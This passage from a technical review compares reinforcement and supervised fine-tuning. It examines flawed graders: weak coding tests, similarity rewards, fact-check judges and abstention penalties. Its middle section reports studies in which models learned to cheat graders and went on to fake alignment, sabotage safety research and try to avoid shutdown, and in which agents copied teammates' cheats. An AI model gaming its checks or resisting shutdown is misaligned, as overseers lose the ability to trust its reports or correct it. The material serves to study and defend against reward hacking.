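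*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, and found 26 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new ones. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset, 170 of 599 such patches (28.4%) failed, across 23 tasks. These percentages apply only to the tasks with weak tests. If passing patches were spread evenly over all 500 Verified tasks, about 0.8% of passes would be wrong, plus any that the new tests also missed.

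A deliberate search finds far more wrong patches that pass. In a study by Rajan, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, an automated attacker found one for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% with only one attempt per task. RFT also searches in a sense, since it samples many answers and reinforces whatever passes. The attacker's success rate may therefore be a better guide than the 0.8% to what could go wrong in training, although ordinary RFT does not set out to find wrong patches.

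Weak tests do not always lead to gaming. In a preregistered experiment covered by the same review, incomplete MBPP tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong passes did not grow over 800 steps, because the incorrect programs passed by accident and the model did not learn a general way to produce more of them.

The outcome can be much worse when the model can alter the grader itself. In one such experiment, Phi-4-mini came to cheat in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the coding problems properly. Its early attempts to cheat failed, and it stopped for a while before trying again and succeeding. A developer who had checked only during that pause would have concluded that the problem was gone.

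### Rewarding similarity to a real patch

Running a project's tests thousands of times is slow, and many projects are hard to set up. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided running code during training. They gathered about 11 million accepted code changes from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write a patch, given the bug report and the relevant files. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the patch matched the developer's.

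This reward produces both wrong passes and wrong failures. If the correct line in a Fibonacci function is `if n < 2:` and a patch has `if n <= 2:`, the two lines have a similarity of 0.95, yet `fib(2)` now returns 2 instead of 1. A correct solution that uses a loop would score much lower against a recursive reference. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equally good solutions. The reward makes RFT more like SFT, since both pull the answer towards one reference, but the model can still choose its own reasoning.

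The model would have learned very little from a stricter reward. When the researchers gave a reward of 1 only for an exact match with the real patch, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training.

Despite its faults, the similarity reward improved performance on real tests. Given the right files and one attempt, the RFT model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% after SFT and 5.4% before training. Much of the gain over the starting model came from better formatting, because only 12.2% of the starting model's edits were usable. Formatting can't explain the lead over SFT, because 96.2% of the SFT model's edits were usable, compared with 95.6% of the RFT model's. With 500 candidate patches per bug and tests to choose among them, the RFT model fixed 41.0%.

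Wei and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside software repair.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | SFT | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | Using code libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | Using code libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, inputs | Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
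| CRUXEval, outputs | Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | Mathematics | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | Mathematics | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

RFT scored highest or tied for highest in every row. The paper says that SFT made the model worse on average, but this result depends on wrong failures under the strict mathematics score, which counts only answers on a line in the required format. If answers in a box also count, SFT's 9.2-point loss in mathematics becomes a 0.8-point gain, and its average over the five kinds of task changes from a 1.3-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. RFT still leads under the lenient score, with an average gain of 3.8 points.

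The two models also trained on different data. The SFT data mixed general coding and conversation data with synthetic repair examples, for which the starting model wrote the reasoning. SFT's losses on short functions and code libraries could therefore come from this mixture rather than from imitation.

### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to game coding tests may also behave worse elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model that was given information about ways to cheat, then trained with RL on real coding tasks whose graders were known to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

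Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Surprisingly, it also helped to state in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on the coding tasks but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct, presumably because cheating no longer broke a rule. The researchers had supplied the information about cheating and chosen the vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

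Another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that learned to cheat in training later engaged in more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

SFT can have the same effect if the demonstrations contain cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a scoring rule while ignoring its purpose. The models then gamed new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down. No grader rewarded any of this behaviour during training.

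Every demonstration in that dataset showed gaming, whereas a real dataset might contain a few such demonstrations by accident. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, ran SFT on reasoning examples, only 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then ran RFT. Two of six models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the SFT stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only stalled. With so few models, the difference in how many cheated means little, but the collapse suggests that a small number of bad demonstrations can worsen the results of later RFT.

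Agents that work together can produce such demonstrations themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents and found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. The agents copied the work they saw and received no training, but a company that later used their work as SFT data would be training on the cheats.

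Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Barber and Denain report that models had already come to cheat less over the year before their interviews, but their interviewees still put resistance to gaming first when judging a grader.

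### Defences

The most direct defence is to close loopholes in the tests before training. For SWE-bench, *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that the patch affects but the old tests never run. It then generates plausible wrong patches that still pass, and writes tests to reject them. The new tests must also accept correct patches that differ from the developer's, or they would replace wrong passes with wrong failures. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close such loopholes rejected the correct patch.

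Well-targeted repairs can take little work. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sample programs per task to predict where weak tests would reward bad code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong passes. In another study, tightening the graders for tool-use tasks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the rate of genuine success unchanged.

A separate set of hidden tests should be kept out of the reward to check whether the model is improving or gaming. A rising reward can't distinguish the two, because training favours whatever passes the reward tests, even if the model never sees them. In the MBPP experiment with incomplete tests, evaluation on held-out problems showed that an 8.4-point gain in reward was almost entirely false.

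Using several graders can block a loophole, but it also fails more correct answers. Suppose an answer must pass two independent graders, each with the error rates from the start of this section. The loophole that passes one of them 90% of the time now earns an average reward of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, while a strategy that is always right earns 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the correct strategy again earns more. But wrong failures rise from 20% to 36%, and J falls from 0.75 to 0.64, so learning from honest answers is slower.

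Combining graders works only if they have different weaknesses. One study in the review by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading language models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. A unit test and a language model probably share fewer weaknesses than two language models do.

Using an accurate grader occasionally can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals, and doing this every tenth step was enough to fix most of the stalled runs. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed the correct grader every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger in their answers, but combined it with correct reasoning.

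Developers can retrain a language-model judge on the tricks that have fooled it. In one experiment, this cut the average number of wrong passes during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that wrong passes had caused. A new search still found tricks that worked on the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. OpenAI advises running a range of good and bad answers through a judge before training to see whether its grades are stable. This catches known weaknesses but may miss others, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker also looked good before training.

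Developers therefore need to audit high-scoring answers during training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the collapse was obvious as soon as GPT-4o's grades diverged from the original ones. Reading answers by hand works for common cheats. If 2% of passing answers are cheats, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, compared with 33% for a sample of 20.

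The reader also has to recognise the cheat. A language model looking for cheating in coding tasks scored 0.45 out of 1 when it saw attempts one at a time and 0.63 when it could compare ten. On subtler cheats, where the code looks reasonable but does not do what the task intended, it scored between 0 and 0.4. The same audit can protect SFT. Khalifa and colleagues found that filtering demonstrations by whether they solved the task, rather than whether they passed the grader, removed the inherited cheating.

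## Fact checks as graders

Unit tests can't check a biography or a medical explanation, and no stored answer covers every true statement a model might make about the subject. A grader for such answers has to look facts up, and other language models do most of that work.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie. In the usual method, a language model first splits the text into claims small enough to check one at a time, such as "she was born in Warsaw". The grader then searches the web or a document collection for evidence on each claim. Next, a language model reads the evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Only the last step is done entirely by ordinary code, which combines the labels, usually into precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

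This was too slow for RFT at first. VeriScore, a checker of this kind that uses Google Search, took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 H100 processors. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking. At that price, checking their RFT run of 4,000 prompts with four rollouts each would have cost $64,000.

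### What a precision score rewards

A model rewarded only for precision, the share of its claims that are correct, does best by saying very little. For example, a model might be able to make ten claims about a person. Two are certain to be right, the next five each have an 80% chance, and the last three each have a one-in-three chance. If it writes all ten, seven are right on average (2 + 4 + 1), for a precision of 0.70. Dropping the three weakest raises precision to 6/7, or 0.86, and keeping only the two certain ones raises it to 1.

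Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore proposed a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{preferred to the reference answer}]$$

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. The third adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model.

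The table applies this to the ten-claim example, with λ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and average values for F. The last answer pads the two certain claims with eight safe facts about the person's profession. Only the seven-claim answer is assumed to beat the reference.

| Answer | Plain precision | First term | With detail | With detail and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
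| The seven likeliest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 | **1.24** |
| The two certain ones | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Two certain, eight padding | **1.00** | **0.91** | **1.15** | 1.15 |

The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also discourages very short answers, because a single true claim now scores only 0.5. Padding then scores highest, and the detail term increases its margin. The seven-claim answer scores highest only if the relevance term has a large enough weight. With μ = 0.1, the weight Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, padding would still score higher here, by 1.15 to 1.04.

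A model can also pad its answer by repeating true claims. If seven of ten claims are right and the model restates one of the true ones ten more times, precision rises from 0.70 (7/10) to 0.85 (17/20). *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, addresses this by grouping similar claims and scoring one from each group.

### Training with fact-check rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For SFT, the starting model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and they kept the most precise answer to each. For RFT, they trained the SFT model further with GRPO on 4,000 other prompts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

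| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| RFT, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RFT, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RFT, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RFT, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

SFT cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, probably because the most precise of ten answers is often a short one. Selecting demonstrations by precision thus creates the same incentive as rewarding it. As expected from the added 1, RFT on precision alone did not shorten the answers, but GPT-4o judged them worse.

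Adding the detail term made this worse. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. Its response described him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The paper's main model was trained without the detail term.

RFT built on the SFT stage and used more prompts, so the table does not compare the two methods on equal data. No humans checked the answers. The final evaluation used different models from those used in training but the same claim-by-claim method, so it could make some of the same mistakes as the training grader.

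Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. It fell to 40.6% with VeriScore as the reward, and only to 60.9% with SFT on the most precise of eight answers. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims.

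The yes/no reward also preserved the quality of ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the score went from 54.7 to 53.9, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2. But that VeriScore reward is described without a relevance term, so it may have been the version that encourages padding. The researchers also planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the model kept its abilities.

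A later experiment with a similar reward had a worse outcome. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if evidence supported every sentence. They measured coverage with a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should include.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of checklist (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
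| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

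The support-only reward also lowered Qwen's creative writing win rate against a fixed opponent, from 20.8% to 10.8%. With the combined reward, the win rate rose to 29.2%, but the model gained only 6 points in fully supported answers, compared with 20 under the support-only reward.

The two all-or-nothing rewards treat missing evidence differently, which may explain part of the difference in results. An answer containing a true detail that the evidence does not mention fails under Wang, Yang and colleagues' rule but passes under Chen, Asai and colleagues' rule, which penalises only contradictions. The weight of the KL penalty also matters. When Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.001 in one test, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

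### When guessing pays

For short factual questions, the main problem is when to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

At L = 0, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. At L = 1 the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 50%, and at L = 3 only above 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they use L = 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

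If abstaining earns a reward of its own, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward is 1 for either a right answer or "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is 100%. Even a certain answer gets no more reward than abstaining, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything. This worked fairly well on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct ones only from about 20% to 18%.

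RFT can teach this only if the model already abstains sometimes. When every rollout in a GRPO group answers, changing L does not change the normalised advantages, because the group contains no abstention to compare with. Without training, models may abstain too rarely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%.

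### Rewarding abstention or demonstrating it

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly. Its reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. One SFT baseline imitated the reference answers. Another, R-Tuning, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" for questions the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without access to documents.

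| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RFT, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RFT, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The R-Tuning model and the RFT model trained with the three-valued reward abstained almost equally often, but the RFT model was much better at choosing when to abstain. It kept nearly all of the starting model's correct answers, while the R-Tuning model lost more than a third of them.

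However, the R-Tuning labels used a much lower threshold than the reward did. If the model had answered a question correctly just once in 256 attempts, the demonstration still gave the reference answer, so SFT taught the model to answer questions it almost always got wrong. A fairer baseline would have used "I don't know" for every question that the model usually got wrong.

The methods also differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. The starting model solved 83.0% of them and the RFT model 84.6%, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. As in the document-classification experiment, SFT had taught the model a response, in this case abstaining, that it then used where it was inappropriate.

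Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but that conclusion depends on how they score the models. On CRAG with retrieved documents, they also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus three times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | **37.2** | −1.6 |
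| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | **3.1** |

Their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This weights the two equally (L = 1), which favours the reward with a 50% threshold. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the reward of +0.5 does best. A developer should therefore decide how harmful a wrong answer is, then set the reward to match.

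### Penalties that are too high, and a separate checker

The formula applies to a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right on each question, and RFT does not necessarily produce such a model. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it was right on 70.1% of the questions it answered. For a question with that chance of success, the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. When the penalty was about four times as large, the model ended up abstaining on almost every question, even those it had always solved.

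The model kept answering when the penalty was only slightly above 2.34. Training can raise the model's success rate, which also raises the highest penalty at which answering still scores better on average than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided a similar collapse on a logic task by rewarding attempts generously at first and lowering the reward once the model had improved. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and raise it later.

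A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate model, a selector, to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with RFT using Qwen3-14B. They trained the selector by supervised learning on 8,000 of Qwen's answers, each labelled right or wrong. On TriviaQA, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The best RFT variant answered 27.6% of questions, with 22.1% of its answers wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2%, with 23.0% wrong.

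The comparison is unequal because RFT used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. Even with fewer questions, an RFT run took about two hours, compared with under 40 minutes for a selector run. The RFT results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish a benefit from any of the three design changes they tested. Neither method transferred well to NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where every method scored below a model that always abstains.

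### OpenAI's security questionnaire

In OpenAI's security-policy example, half of the reward comes from an exact match on the label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half from GPT-4o's score for the explanation. GPT-4o's prompt contains the policy, a reference explanation and several scored examples.

One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. Under the policy, the company encrypts stored data, but the policy does not mention data in transit, so the right label is "needs review". With that label, an explanation that gives this reason scores 1, and the total reward is also 1. If the label is right but the explanation claims that the company encrypts data in transit, the explanation would probably score 0.5 under GPT-4o's instructions, for a total of 0.75. Under the same instructions, an answer with invented policy details should score 0. GPT-4o could follow either rule,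 so a false security assurance could still receive most of the reward.

The exact match is a program in the strict sense, so it errs only if the stored label is wrong. But it rewards guessing. "Needs review" earns credit only when it is the stored label, and a wrong "yes" scores no lower than a wrong "needs review". This is the L = 0 case, so an unsure model's best strategy is to pick the most likely label.

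A larger problem is that the guide's sample training prompts contain only the question. The judge has the policy, but the model in training does not, so the model would have to learn the policy's contents from its scores. Until then, training would reward lucky guesses about the company. Including the policy in the prompt would fix this and also let the model use a new version when the policy changes. The developer would still have to update the judge's copy and the stored labels.

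### Missing evidence and misleading style

A fact-checking grader's accuracy depends on the evidence it finds. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. If an answer contains a false detail that none of those pages addresses, the grader finds no contradiction and passes the answer. Requiring support for every sentence prevents this error, but also fails true details that the pages don't mention. Stored pages also go out of date. If they name a minister who has since left office, the grader rewards the old name and rejects the new one.

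Exact matching also marks some correct answers to short factual questions wrong because of their wording, as it does in mathematics. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a medical example in which the model answered "gallstone ileus" and the reference was "gall stone ileus". Exact matching would score this 0. A grader that weighted text similarity at 85% and exact match at 15% gave it 0.82, but also gave 0.48 to "hypopituitarism" when the correct answer was "pituitary adenoma". Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses graded by exact match and found that 40 of those marked wrong were correct, though they had not chosen the sample to measure the overall error rate.

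Style can mislead a judge even when the judge has the right evidence. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced their yes/no verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same language model, the model in training learned to raise its score by writing in styles the judge rated highly. Training with a judge of general answer quality raised the share of wrong claims from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the reward did little to encourage accuracy.

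### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

SFT does not use a judge during training, but its demonstrations can be harmful even if every statement in them is true. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that models learn new facts slowly in SFT, and that as they learn them, they give more wrong answers to questions about facts they already knew. The usual explanation was that demonstrations containing facts new to a model teach it to state things it has no basis for.

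The *TruthRL* results fit this finding. After SFT on the reference answers, Llama's wrong answers rose by 22.1 points. The model stopped abstaining entirely, so 14.8 of those points came from questions it would previously have declined. The other 7.3 match the fall in correct answers, so SFT did more harm than just making the model more willing to guess.

Newer work suggests that new facts also interfere with similar old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model taught that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the invented place had a code such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of a city-like name, even with many new facts. The paper found that if the new facts are not needed, freezing some of the model's parameters lets it learn the task without losing old knowledge.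 If they are needed, self-distillation, in which the model serves as its own teacher, preserves more of what it knew.

Developers can also change the demonstrations. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes earlier work that replaced reference answers with the starting model's own, or removed claims the model was uncertain about. Another approach is to teach the model the facts through continued pretraining before SFT.

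Adding an expression of doubt to the demonstrations may not be enough. In the version of R-Tuning that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes, each demonstration gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the starting model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. The model learns to express doubt, but it still trains on facts it did not know.
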